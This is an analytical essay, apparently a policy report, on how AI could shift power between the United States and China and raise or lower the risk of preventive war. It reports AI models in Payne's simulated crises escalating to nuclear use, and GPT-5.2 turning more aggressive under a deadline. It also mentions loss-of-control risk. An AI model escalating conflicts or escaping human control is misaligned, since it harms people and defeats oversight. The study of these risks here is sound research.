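On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their governments had met in Geneva that May for a first round of talks on the risks of AI. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now made a commitment of this kind.

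The Lima statement was easy to accept, since no government wants a machine to start a nuclear war. It contains no means of checking compliance, and it covers only the last of the six steps from sensor to decision. AI could still pick out the radar signals that look like missiles, estimate where they will land and draft the president's options. If the president had ten minutes and every screen showed an attack under way, his legal control over the decision would mean little in practice.

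Wider agreements have begun to deal with the earlier steps. Nearly 60 countries, not including China, had endorsed an American-led declaration on military AI by October 2024. The declaration calls on states to train personnel to understand what their systems can and can't do, and to reduce automation bias. A provisional text from UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 includes a similar measure. The West Point results give some reason to think such training could work, at least for junior officers who have a picture to check.

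A state may also see an advantage in giving up control. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat may be more believable if an automated system would carry it out, because the leader can't lose her nerve. But more believable threats don't necessarily make a rival back down. When two copies of Claude played each other in Payne's games, both had strong records of doing what they said, yet the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh.

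## How the economic and military routes feed each other

The AI models that Hegseth wants throughout the American armed forces are commercial products, and companies developed them mainly for civilian customers. The economic and military routes therefore overlap. A simple formula helps to find where:

military strength = output × share spent on forces × forces per dollar × effectiveness

AI in the economy raises output, and governments and voters decide what share of it goes to the military. Industry determines how many shells or drones a dollar buys, and AI in weapons and headquarters can make each one more effective. Nobody can measure effectiveness precisely, but separating these factors makes it easier to see whether a change acts through the economic or the military route.

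### How wealth becomes armed force

China and Germany have both greatly increased their military spending, but in different ways. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets, estimates that China spent 62 percent more in 2025 than in 2016, after inflation. China's military spending was about 1.7 percent of GDP in both years, so the increase came from economic growth. Germany's spending rose by 118 percent, mostly because it went from 1.1 to 2.3 percent of GDP.

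Germany changed its borrowing rules so that it could spend more on its military. Its "debt brake" limits the government's deficit to 0.35 percent of GDP, but military spending above 1 percent of GDP no longer counts towards that limit. The government has pledged to raise military spending to 3.5 percent of GDP by 2029. That would increase it by about half even if the economy didn't grow. An extra percentage point of growth a year would take more than 40 years to produce the same increase.

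A government can raise the military's share of GDP only so far, though. Russia's military spending is 7.5 percent of GDP and 20 percent of the state budget. Since 2022 it has spent more each year on military-related social policy, while civilian social spending has fallen. Growth lets a state buy more forces without such cuts, so it matters more in a rivalry that lasts for decades than in one that may lead to war next year.

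A country also needs factories to turn its money into arms. In April 2025, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that Russia made as much ammunition in three months as the whole alliance made in a year, with an economy only 5 percent as large. If he was right, Russia was making 80 times as much ammunition for each dollar of GDP. The Conflict Intelligence Team notes that Rutte did not say whether he meant only one calibre of artillery shell. In a speech that June, published by NATO (2025), Rutte called on the allies to win a "new war of production".

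Rutte announced that November that NATO had overtaken Russia in ammunition production, again without giving figures (Defence Industry Europe, *NATO now producing more ammunition than Russia, says Secretary General Mark Rutte*). He attributed Russia's earlier lead to previous arms build-ups, a wartime economy and faster access to scarce materials. NATO (2026) reports $37 billion of investment in the alliance's defence industry in a single year, and expects capacity for about four million shells a year by 2027. The richer side seems to have caught up, but it took more than three years from Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Army Recognition reported that an American target of 100,000 shells a month had slipped into 2026.

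AI could make an economy much richer without increasing its capacity to produce weapons. If the gains come in insurance and software, they raise tax revenue but don't add factories that make artillery shells. During the American data-centre boom, spending on factory construction fell.

### What civilian and military technology give each other

Dual-use technology, such as the public image-recognition models behind Ukraine's drone guidance, has both civilian and military uses. Governments find it hard to keep such technology from an enemy. According to SIPRI, Russia gets dual-use components from or through countries that have not joined Western sanctions. The sanctions have raised Russia's costs, because the new suppliers charge more, but have not stopped it from expanding its use of drones.

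Armies can also rent civilian computing. In *National Power After AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Daniels and Chang (2021) observe that the US government's supercomputers tend to be specialised for other work and to have security rules that make them hard to share. Commercial cloud services may therefore suit some military AI better.

Military demand can pay for civilian technology in return, though the best-measured recent case involves police demand. Beraja and colleagues found that police contracts led Chinese companies to write more commercial software as well. In the United States, military spending on AI is still small compared with civilian spending. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*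 (2026). American companies spend more than four thousand times that amount on data centres each year. The $54.6 billion that the Pentagon requested for autonomous warfare would be a much bigger stimulus, though a lot of it would probably go to aircraft and boats.

### Competition for chips, energy and people

Military and civilian AI projects compete for engineers, chips and electricity. An engineer who is writing targeting software, for example, can't also be improving a hospital's scheduling. War can also interrupt the supply of these inputs, as the conflict with Iran did by disrupting shipments of Qatari helium, which is used to make chips.

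In peacetime, the two uses compete mainly through prices. The Pentagon's full request for autonomous warfare equals only about 6.5 percent of annual spending on data centres, so technology companies probably affect chip prices and AI engineers' wages more than the armed forces do. If the boom pushes up interest rates, as in Furman's simulations, arms manufacturers also pay more to borrow.

Heavy civilian use of AI could become a military advantage in a long war. If military work uses 2 percent of a country's AI chips and the government requisitions another 8 percent from civilian data centres, military computing grows fivefold without any new chips. The companies that relied on the requisitioned chips lose output. Daniels and Chang suggest that defence planners may come to count a country's supply of AI chips as they once counted adults of military age.

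### When a supplier refuses

A government can requisition a data centre more easily than it can make a company build the model it wants. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms that ruled out using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws its timeline of the dispute from a court opinion. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth demanded that the company accept an "all lawful uses" clause within three days, and it refused on the 26th. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, his chief information officer ordered the department to remove it as soon as practical and within 180 days.

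Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The courts have reached opposite results under two different laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she found the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the risk that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly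 and cause a military operation to fail. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

The Pentagon depended on Claude enough to allow up to six months to remove it. But Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, many times the value of its contract. Threatening a supplier's civilian sales can thus give a defence ministry more leverage than its own purchases do. That leverage is of limited use if the ministry needs the model. When several laboratories offer similar models, a ministry can replace one of them with some disruption. If only one laboratory had a model that could do an important task, excluding it could weaken the country's forces relative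 to a rival's.

Foreign suppliers are harder to replace, because a government cannot regulate them and may need years to build its own plants. Ahmed and Chorev use the term "geopolitical AI stack" for the layers of capability that a state needs to gain power from AI (*Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They argue that even the leaders depend too much on outside resources and other countries to turn an AI lead easily into dominance. They also expect middle powers seeking more independence to fall further behind. Taiwan's position in chipmaking supports the first claim but complicates the second, since a fairly small economy controls something that both great powers need.

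### What different measures count

The choice of measure can decide which route seems more important. Gross output, or GDP, puts the United States about 1.5 times ahead of China if China's economy is 65 percent as large. SIPRI's figures put American military spending 2.8 times ahead. Beckley's measure of net resources gives a much larger lead. He multiplies GDP by GDP per head, as a rough way to subtract what a large population consumes:

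net resources = GDP × (GDP ÷ population) = GDP² ÷ population

China has four times America's population and 65 percent of its output, so its net resources are 0.65² ÷ 4, or about 0.11, of America's. This gives America more than nine times China's net resources. Adjusting for China's lower prices would shrink the lead, but even if the adjustment made the two economies equal in size, America would still have four times as much.

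The formula squares output, so it magnifies economic gains. If AI raises a country's output by 10 percent relative to its rival while both populations stay the same, the country's relative net resources rise by 21 percent (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21).

The Composite Index of National Capability, which political scientists have used for decades, instead averages a state's share of the world total in six categories: population, urban population, iron and steel, energy use, soldiers and military spending. It does not measure software or how well an army fights.

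The next table compares a 10 percent gain in output with a purely military gain, in which AI doubles every weapon's hit rate and the budget stays the same. It assumes that the country whose output grows keeps spending the same share of GDP on its forces. For the composite index, it assumes that energy use and military spending rise by 10 percent and the other four categories don't change. The last row uses Lanchester's formula, in which strength is quality times the square of the number of units.

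| Measure | AI raises output by 10 percent | AI doubles the hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 10 percent | 0 |
| Beckley's net resources | 21 percent | 0 |
| Composite index | about 3 percent | 0 |
| Lanchester strength | 21 percent | 100 percent |

An analyst who uses any of the first three measures will conclude that military AI has no effect, while one who uses only Lanchester's formula will probably conclude that it matters far more than growth, especially since the extra weapons in the middle column could take years to build.

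Beckley's formula is especially weak for large, unequal countries. The international relations blog Duck of Minerva objected that low incomes can make forces cheaper to build, and that China's middle class alone, at about 250 million people, was not much smaller than the whole American population of the time. Suppose 300 million people produce $20 trillion, and a billion poorer people then join them, producing $3 trillion and consuming all of it. The original surplus is still there, but the formula gives a 69 percent fall in net resources. AI adds another difficulty because the formula subtracts for what people consume but not for what machines consume. Data centres use up resources too, and their owners have to replace chips that wear out or become obsolete.

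### How a poorer state can offset its lag

In 1938, Japan had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its output, according to Daniels and Chang. By Beckley's formula, that gave it 2 percent of America's net resources. Yet it built a navy that challenged the United States in war, partly through its early use of aircraft carriers. This innovation gave Japan a chance at the start, but it lacked the shipyards to replace its losses, and America's far larger economy outbuilt it within a few years.

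Ukraine is a more recent example. SIPRI's figures imply that its economy is about a twelfth the size of Russia's. But Ukraine spends 40 percent of GDP on its military, which narrows the gap in military spending to a little over two to one. Cheap drones, increasingly with AI guidance, have helped it offset much of the rest. Foreign money and weapons have helped too. By the end of 2025, the United States alone had paid out $65.1 billion from its special military funding for Ukraine. Russia has responded by buying large numbers of cheap drones, so Ukraine has to keep innovating to hold its position.

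### Does AI change what counts as power?

Daniels and Chang argue that no measure of power works everywhere, because power depends on the opponent and the kind of contest. They add that a major technology changes which resources count. Railways made access to steel more important, and nuclear weapons did the same for uranium. They expect AI to have three effects of this kind:

- It creates new elements of power: data, AI engineers, computing power and organisations that can adapt to AI.
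- It changes the value of old ones. Population counts for less as machines replace workers and soldiers, and scientists count for more because AI multiplies what they can do.
- It changes the goals that states pursue. Before industrialisation, conquest was a main way to get richer, but afterwards states could raise productivity instead. AI could tempt governments towards surveillance at home and information warfare abroad. More than 1.5 percent of East Germans worked or informed for the secret police, and software could do much of that work more cheaply.

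Later evidence supports parts of this argument. The United States now restricts exports of advanced chips as it would a strategic resource. But its large lead in computing power has not produced a proportionate lead in models; the best open Chinese model is only about three months behind. Computing power may matter more for running AI across a whole economy or army than for training it in one laboratory.

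The claim about population looks premature for war. A human pilot still chooses the target for each of Ukraine's guided drones, and the contest over shells shows that steel and explosives still matter a great deal. The claim about scientists could be backwards. Daniels and Chang cite AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and can replace slow, skilled laboratory work. It makes biologists more productive, but it also helps countries where few people have those skills. If AI does more research by itself, a country's scientists could matter less and its computing power more.

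The Chinese police purchases that Beraja and colleagues studied are some evidence that goals have changed. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that at least one large state still wants territory, even if AI has also given it new aims.

The dispute with Anthropic suggests that the list should also include a government's authority over the companies that own the models. The United States has the engineers and computing power, but its armed forces couldn't use one of the country's leading models on the terms they wanted.

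The theory also gives no weights for its new elements, so analysts can't use it to predict which country will gain. Daniels and Chang call the countries that lead on these elements "unsurprising", and their list runs from the United States and China to Germany and Russia. Most were already rich or militarily strong, so an index that included the new elements might add little to what analysts could learn from GDP and military spending. Ukraine, which was not on the list in 2021, was among the most experienced users of AI in war five years later.

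### Common causes, double counting and delays

AI use in companies and in the armed forces can rise together without either causing the other. A large supply of engineers may increase both. Ukraine's software industry, for example, helped its drone makers but had grown up before the war. An analyst who ignored this common cause would attribute one route's effects to the other.

Double counting is easier to correct. Suppose AI raises output by 3 percent and makes each weapon 10 percent more effective, while the military's share of GDP stays the same. Military strength then rises by 13.3 percent (1.03 × 1.10 = 1.133). An analyst who adds this to the 3 percent rise in economic power, for a total of 16.3 percent, has counted the growth twice, because the 13.3 percent already includes it. Only the 10 percent gain in weapon effectiveness comes from the direct route.

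Composite indices can hide the same mistake. An index that includes GDP, military spending and Beckley's formula counts one increase in output at least three times. How much this matters depends on the weights. In the power index of Australia's Lowy Institute, a forecast version of Beckley's formula has a weight of 0.83 percent (*Economic capability 2035*, 2026), so doubling a country's score on it would barely move the total.

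AI's economic and military effects arrive after different delays. New software can improve a drone within months, but NATO needed years to expand shell production, and productivity gains may take decades to pay for a larger fleet. Comparing this year's AI use with this year's military strength will therefore miss most of AI's effect through the economic route. The comparison may also reflect earlier economic growth. Most of China's 62 percent rise in military spending came before generative AI was in wide use, so China's recent gains in AI can't explain it.

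## How a shift in power leads to war or to accommodation

Because the effects of AI arrive over years, rivals can often see a change in relative power coming and decide how to respond. In 1958, the political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued in his power-transition theory that great-power war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the leading state. If the challenger is content with the existing order, as the United States largely was when it overtook Britain, the change can pass peacefully. But the theory doesn't explain why two states that both know a war would be very costly don't agree on new terms instead of fighting.

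### Why a deal usually exists

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon imagines two states that have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so any split that gives each side more than $30 is better for both than war. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range.

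The range exists because fighting leaves less to share, and it remains when one side gets stronger. If one state had an 80 percent chance of winning, fighting would be worth $60 to it and nothing to the other. They could still agree on any split that gave the stronger state between $60 and $100. A shift in power therefore changes the terms of the deal, but doesn't by itself give either state a reason to fight.

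Fearon accepts that some leaders are irrational and that others start wars whose harm falls on their citizens. But he argues that even careful leaders can fail to reach a deal, mainly because of private information and the commitment problem.

### Private information

If each state is sure it would win, each expects to gain $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. With these costs, the bargaining range disappears once the two states' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140 percent.

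The states could compare what they know, but each has reasons to hide some things and exaggerate others. A state that reveals a cyber weapon to prove its strength gives the other side a chance to fix the flaw the weapon exploits. A weak state gains by pretending to be strong, so its rival discounts what it says. Leaders may then have to risk war to be believed.

AI decision support could help with part of this problem. Fearon points out that war is so complicated that two governments with the same facts may still disagree about who would win. He suspects that such disagreement matters more than secrets about military strength. He knew of no clear case in which a leader took an opponent's firmness in a crisis as a sign that his own side was more likely to lose. Better analysis could bring governments' estimates of who would win closer together, but it would do less about facts that a rival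 keeps hidden.

Learning more about a rival can make a state more willing to fight. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted and kept making concessions to find out. They became more willing to fight as they learned that nothing they would concede could satisfy him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's aims in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

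### The commitment problem

A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, because no court or police force can hold it to that promise. This is called a commitment problem. The declining state may therefore fight now to avoid the terms it would have to accept later, even if, as Fearon stresses, it does not expect to be attacked. In 1914, German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but Germany would have had no reason to believe it.

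A model with two periods shows how large the shift has to be. Suppose that everything in dispute is worth 1 in each period, and that the winner of a war keeps it all for both. The declining state would win with probability p now and p′ later. Fighting costs it c per period, and δ is the weight it gives to the second period. If it attacks now, it can expect

(p − c) + δ(p − c)

If it waits, the most the rising state can give it today is everything, which is worth 1. In the second period, the rising state will offer only enough to prevent a war, which is p′ − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most

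1 + δ(p′ − c)

Attacking is better when

δ(p − p′) > 1 − p + c

With p = 0.7, c = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, the right side is 0.4, so the drop in p must exceed about 0.42. The declining state attacks only if its chance of winning is about to fall from 70 percent to below 28 percent.

Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war is about to fall to 20 percent. Both states would be better off than in a war if the rising state gave the declining state 65 percent of the benefits in both periods. But once the second period arrives, the rising state can offer only 10 percent, and the declining state will have to accept. The declining state expects this, so it attacks in the first period.

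### Why a slow decline can still be dangerous

Few international disputes end after two periods. If the winner of a war would keep its gains indefinitely, a concession today is worth only one year's benefits, while the loss of power affects every later year. The condition becomes

δ(p − p′) > (1 − δ)(1 − p + c)

The right side is now 20 times smaller, because 1 − δ is 0.05. With the same numbers, the state gains by attacking if its chance of winning is about to fall by just over 2 percentage points, to below 68 percent.

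This result depends heavily on which state gains from keeping the peace. As in Fearon's model, it assumes that the rising state makes all the later offers and leaves the declining state no better off than if it had fought. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers and keeps what the two states save by not fighting, so it has much more to lose from a war.

| Case | Drop in the chance of winning that makes an attack pay |
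|---|---|
| Two periods | 42 points |
| No end date, rising state keeps the gains from peace | 2 points |
| No end date, declining state keeps the gains from peace | 13 points |

The last row assumes that war destroys a tenth of what is in dispute. Even if the declining state cared about the distant future as much as the present, the figure would not fall below 11 points. Under Powell's general rule, war results when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. Krainin (2015) adds that a fairly slow shift can also cause a preventive war, sometimes only after a delay, if the shift persists.

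### Growth, breakthroughs and better forecasts

Ordinary economic overtaking is slow even by the strictest of these standards. If a country's chance of winning a war equaled its share of the two rivals' combined output, the United States would have a 61 percent chance with China's economy at 65 percent of America's. Real wars are less predictable, but this gives a sense of scale. If China grew 2 percentage points faster, America's chance would fall by about half a point a year. For an attack to be worthwhile in the 2-point case above, America's chance would have to fall by about 2.6 points a year, which would require a growth gap of about 11 percentage points.

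Gaps of that size appear only in scenarios where AI transforms growth. Sytsma's 100-fold lead, for example, requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower. If the United States did that, China's chance of winning a war would fall by about 5 percentage points in the first year, and a fall of about 4 would be enough to make attacking worthwhile for China.

A sudden military breakthrough is more dangerous than a gradual shift because the other side's whole drop in power comes at once. It could also reward whoever strikes first. Suppose a state wins 60 percent of the time if it attacks and only 35 percent if it waits to be attacked, and each side loses the equivalent of 10 percent of the disputed benefits by fighting. The advantage of striking first is 25 points, more than the combined loss of 20, so no division of the benefits removes both sides' temptation to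 attack. Fearon doubts that such advantages often cause wars by themselves. Even in 1914, leaders worried about striking first only late in the crisis, and he thinks these advantages mainly leave less room for a deal when something else has gone wrong.

A concession can also shift the balance of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. Similarly, a settlement that gave China control of Taiwan's chip plants might change the balance in computing power, and so the terms of every later settlement. The change would probably be smaller than it looks, since the plants also depend on foreign suppliers.

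Decision support changes what each side knows about these shifts, but it may not solve a commitment problem, in which the two sides already agree about their relative power. If AI systems in Washington and Beijing both forecast a 40-point shift within two years, the declining side would have a clearer reason to act before then. GPT-5.2 became more aggressive under a deadline in Payne's simulated crises, which suggests that a model might also give worse advice at such a moment.

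### Shifts that a rival cannot see

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that large, rapid shifts in power usually come from decisions to invest in weapons and rarely from economic growth. A rival that can see the investment can usually prevent it by threatening to attack before the weapons are ready. If the rival can't see it, a state may try to build the weapons in secret and reveal them once they are finished. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 was such an attack, and the weapons programmes that the invaders expected to find did not exist.

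Even a small suspicion that a rival is near a secret breakthrough can give a state reason to attack. Suppose the breakthrough would cut the state's chance of winning a war from 70 to 10 percent. If the rising rival would take all the later gains, the threatened state does better by attacking when the chance that the breakthrough is coming exceeds about 3.5 percent. In Powell's version, the threshold is about 22 percent. No intelligence agency could confidently rule out a 3.5 percent chance that a rival laboratory was close to an important discovery.

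Outsiders can see an AI programme's large data centres and estimate their power use, but they can't see a better training method. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the long, uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. She thinks fast development could be safer if governments could follow one another's progress through published tests and measures of computing. Seeing this progress would reduce the problem of private information, but fast development could worsen the commitment problem, because the rival would lose more power each year. Miles Brundage objects in the same collection that speed also leads companies to cut corners on safety and security.

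Uncertainty can also favour peace. *Peaceful Uncertainty* finds that models of the commitment problem predict too many wars because they assume states know how power will shift. In practice, governments estimate these shifts from past and present capabilities and keep revising their estimates. A government that doubts whether AGI is near has less reason to risk a war over it.

### What happened in earlier power shifts

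The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. His claim covers only wars, so it can't show how often power shifts lead to war. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous* (Lee, 2006) examines 12 shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945, including some that passed peacefully. Lee argues that war was likely when the declining state planned to win by rapid manoeuvre, and unlikely when it expected a long war of attrition. Twelve cases are too few to settle the matter, but the finding suggests that AI weapons would be most dangerous if leaders believed the weapons made a quick victory possible. AI-guided drones have spread in the war in Ukraine without producing a quick victory, which should discourage that belief.

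A state's political system may also affect how it responds to decline. Randall Schweller, in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, found that declining authoritarian powers had preferred preventive war, while no democracy had started one against a rising challenger. Declining democracies had instead made concessions, formed alliances or built up their own strength. He wrote before the US invasion of Iraq, which was partly preventive, though Iraq was not close to overtaking the United States.

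Preventive motives persisted after 1945. *Putin's Preventive War* (2025) interprets Russia's invasion of Ukraine as preventive and also cites China's intervention in Korea in 1950, which stopped American-led forces from unifying the peninsula on China's border. In both cases, the attacker responded to a change in its neighbourhood and was in no immediate danger of invasion.

### Attacking a rival's AI programme

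A state that fears a rival's AI could attack without invading, by hacking the rival's laboratories, sabotaging power supplies, assassinating researchers or firing missiles at data centres. In a passage from *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* quoted in Jack Clark's *Import AI 430* (2025), Burdette and Demelash say they think the danger is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. They would normally want leaders to understand how powerful AI could become, but leaders who believe it may be more willing to attack.

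*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, at first with covert cyberattacks and later perhaps with strikes on data centres. Because each state would know this in advance, none would make the attempt.

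In the bargaining model, sabotage gives the declining state a less damaging option than war, and the threat of it could stop the shift in power from happening. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak, because a nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM a state has to act on its own judgement that a rival's research has gone too far. It therefore faces the problem that Debs and Monteiro describe. Karl Mueller, who assessed the proposal in Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, also doubts that retaliation in kind would deter a state that was losing. In his essay in the Kreps collection, he compares such a state to a chess player who is happy to give up a rook for the opponent's queen.

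An option that takes few resources can also be too tempting. Suppose sabotage has an even chance of delaying a breakthrough by one year, and that delay would spare the saboteur a loss of 30 percent of a year's benefits. On average, the saboteur gains 15 percent of a year's benefits. If a resulting war would destroy five years' benefits, sabotage is worthwhile as long as the risk of war is below 3 percent. Nobody can estimate such a risk precisely enough to distinguish a 2 percent chance from a 10 percent chance.

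The proposal's answer to this is that the threat already exists. Data centres are hard to protect, and rivals have reasons to attack them whether or not anyone writes a doctrine, so it would be better to agree on warnings and limits. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* accepts that the transition is dangerous but proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats. The two approaches conflict because MAIM works only if data centres stay vulnerable, and resilience means protecting them. Mueller notes that a state's vulnerability reassures its rival, so the state can't maximise both protection and reassurance.

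Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces, regardless of who reaches AGI first. A state that expects to survive coming second has less reason to attack the leader. The strategy seems the safest of the three proposals, since it would still be useful if AGI took decades or if no rival intended an attack. But such protection is expensive, and an attacker needs to find only one weak point.

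### Racing as a prisoner's dilemma

States also choose how fast to develop AI. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* treats this as a choice between the benefits of being first and the risks of moving fast. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

Whether the AI race has this structure depends on how dangerous governments think it is. Suppose a state gains 2 if it races alone and loses 4 if only its rival races. Each state that races also causes both states to lose r through accidents or loss of control. If both race, neither gains a lead and each loses 2r.

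| Cost r of each state's racing | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race | Race |
| 3 | Hold back | Race |
| 5 | Hold back | Hold back |

Only the first row is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, each state will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, so inspections could be enough to end the race. In the third, neither state needs an agreement. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, rejects the usual label. The label matters because a government that wrongly believes it is in the first row will see no point in negotiating.

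*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage to the states' choices. If the states play only once, they sabotage each other, which is the outcome MAIM is meant to prevent. When Root includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that escapes control, the states can have reason to cooperate.

Even willing governments would find an agreement hard to check. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Kreps collection that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would need access to each country's secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel whose standards, such as distinct hardware, would make military systems easier to recognise. In Fearon's theory, rising states can also give away some of their new strength. In the 18th and 19th centuries, a power that gained territory sometimes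 let others make compensating gains. A modern equivalent might be guaranteed access to computing power, though the leader could switch off a cloud service much more easily than it could take back a province.

### Nuclear weapons, trade and slow diffusion

Fearon, who described the commitment problem in 1995, argued in a 2025 essay that AGI was unlikely to justify a preventive war between nuclear powers. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. If AGI made the United States or China much richer, the other's nuclear weapons would still protect it. An attacker would have to use AI to find and destroy almost every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at once, in an operation it could not rehearse. The defender could add decoys, or even smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities.

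The bargaining model leads to the same conclusion if war is destructive enough. A state with a 70 percent chance of winning gains nothing by attacking if its losses from the war would exceed 70 percent of the value of what is in dispute, however fast its power is falling. Its losses in a nuclear war would be far greater than that.

This argument is convincing for invasion but much weaker for smaller attacks. Mueller notes that a threat of nuclear retaliation is hard to believe when the attack is limited or covert, as sabotage of a data centre could be. China's intervention in Korea shows that a state without nuclear weapons may fight a nuclear power outside that power's territory. Fearon himself expects that AI could help a state seize less vital territory, and he lists Taiwan among the disputes that could lead to nuclear war. A government that feared a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear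 forces might also attack, even if the rival's plan would never have worked.

Trade also discourages war, since both the United States and China would lose output if trade stopped. But trade restrains a state only while it expects the trade to continue. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 after losing access to American oil. American chip controls have already reduced trade in the goods that matter most for AI, so China would lose less of that trade in a conflict. A rising state can also use its partner's fear of losing trade to demand concessions, which may preserve peace on terms the partner dislikes.

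Slow diffusion makes war less likely by spreading the shift in power over time. If a state's chance of winning falls by 42 points over 20 years, the average fall is 2.1 points a year. That is right at the threshold for war in the strictest version of the model and far below the threshold in Powell's version. Fearon expects such delays because even a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Delays also give the declining state time to adapt, form alliances or copy the technology.

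Fast copying also makes an attack less attractive to the follower by shortening its decline. In the earlier example, the declining state could gain 0.4 today by accepting its rival's best offer instead of fighting. It would lose less than that from a 30-point drop that lasted only a year, so it would do better to wait. Mueller thinks China might even prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to use faster.

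But a lead that fades reverses the commitment problem. The leader expects to be weaker soon and can't rely on the follower to be generous later. By the same calculation, a leader facing that 30-point fall would have more reason to attack than one with a permanent advantage.

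## How analysts separate the channels in forecasts

A declining state needs to know why it is declining before it can respond well. It may need its firms to adopt AI faster if its economy is growing too slowly, or new air defences within months if its current ones can't stop a rival's drones. A forecast that only predicts which side AI will favour doesn't help it choose. Analysts have therefore tried to list the channels separately and estimate them using computer models, scenarios, expert surveys, or narrow questions whose answers anyone can check later.

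### Lists of channels

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI exists or is close, and names five mechanisms through which it could shift power between the United States and China. Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* describes five races between the two countries. Jackson credits Joel Predd, a colleague at RAND, with defining the same five races in 2025.

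| Channel | CNAS's mechanisms | Kahl and Mitre's races |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Economic growth and productive capacity | Using AI across the economy |
| Social cohesion | Downstream political effects (the closest match) | Part of the economic race, as managing disruption |
| Weapons and operations | New military capabilities | Using AI in national security organisations |
| Advice to commanders and leaders | No separate entry | Part of the national security race |
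| Influence abroad | Influence over the global information environment | Shaping the global AI ecosystem |
| Accidents and loss of control | Large-scale misalignment or loss of control | The race to the bottom on safety |
| Building the best models | Assumed from the start | The race to innovate |

The race to innovate doesn't belong with the other races, because a better model changes a country's power only when people use it in factories, ministries or weapons, and the other races already cover those uses. A forecaster who credited the United States for leading in models, and again for the growth those models produce, would count one advantage twice. Kahl and Mitre come close to saying this, since they expect victory to depend on who uses the technology most effectively. CNAS avoids the problem by assuming AGI and then asking whether a country could turn it into wealth, power and influence.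 It warns that a country could fail to do so, for example because AGI costs more than other ways of doing the same job.

Accidents also overlap with other entries. If AI agents shut down a power grid, output falls, so analysts shouldn't subtract that loss again if their growth forecast already includes it. Loss of control, by contrast, could weaken both countries, so it might be a disaster for each without changing their relative power much.

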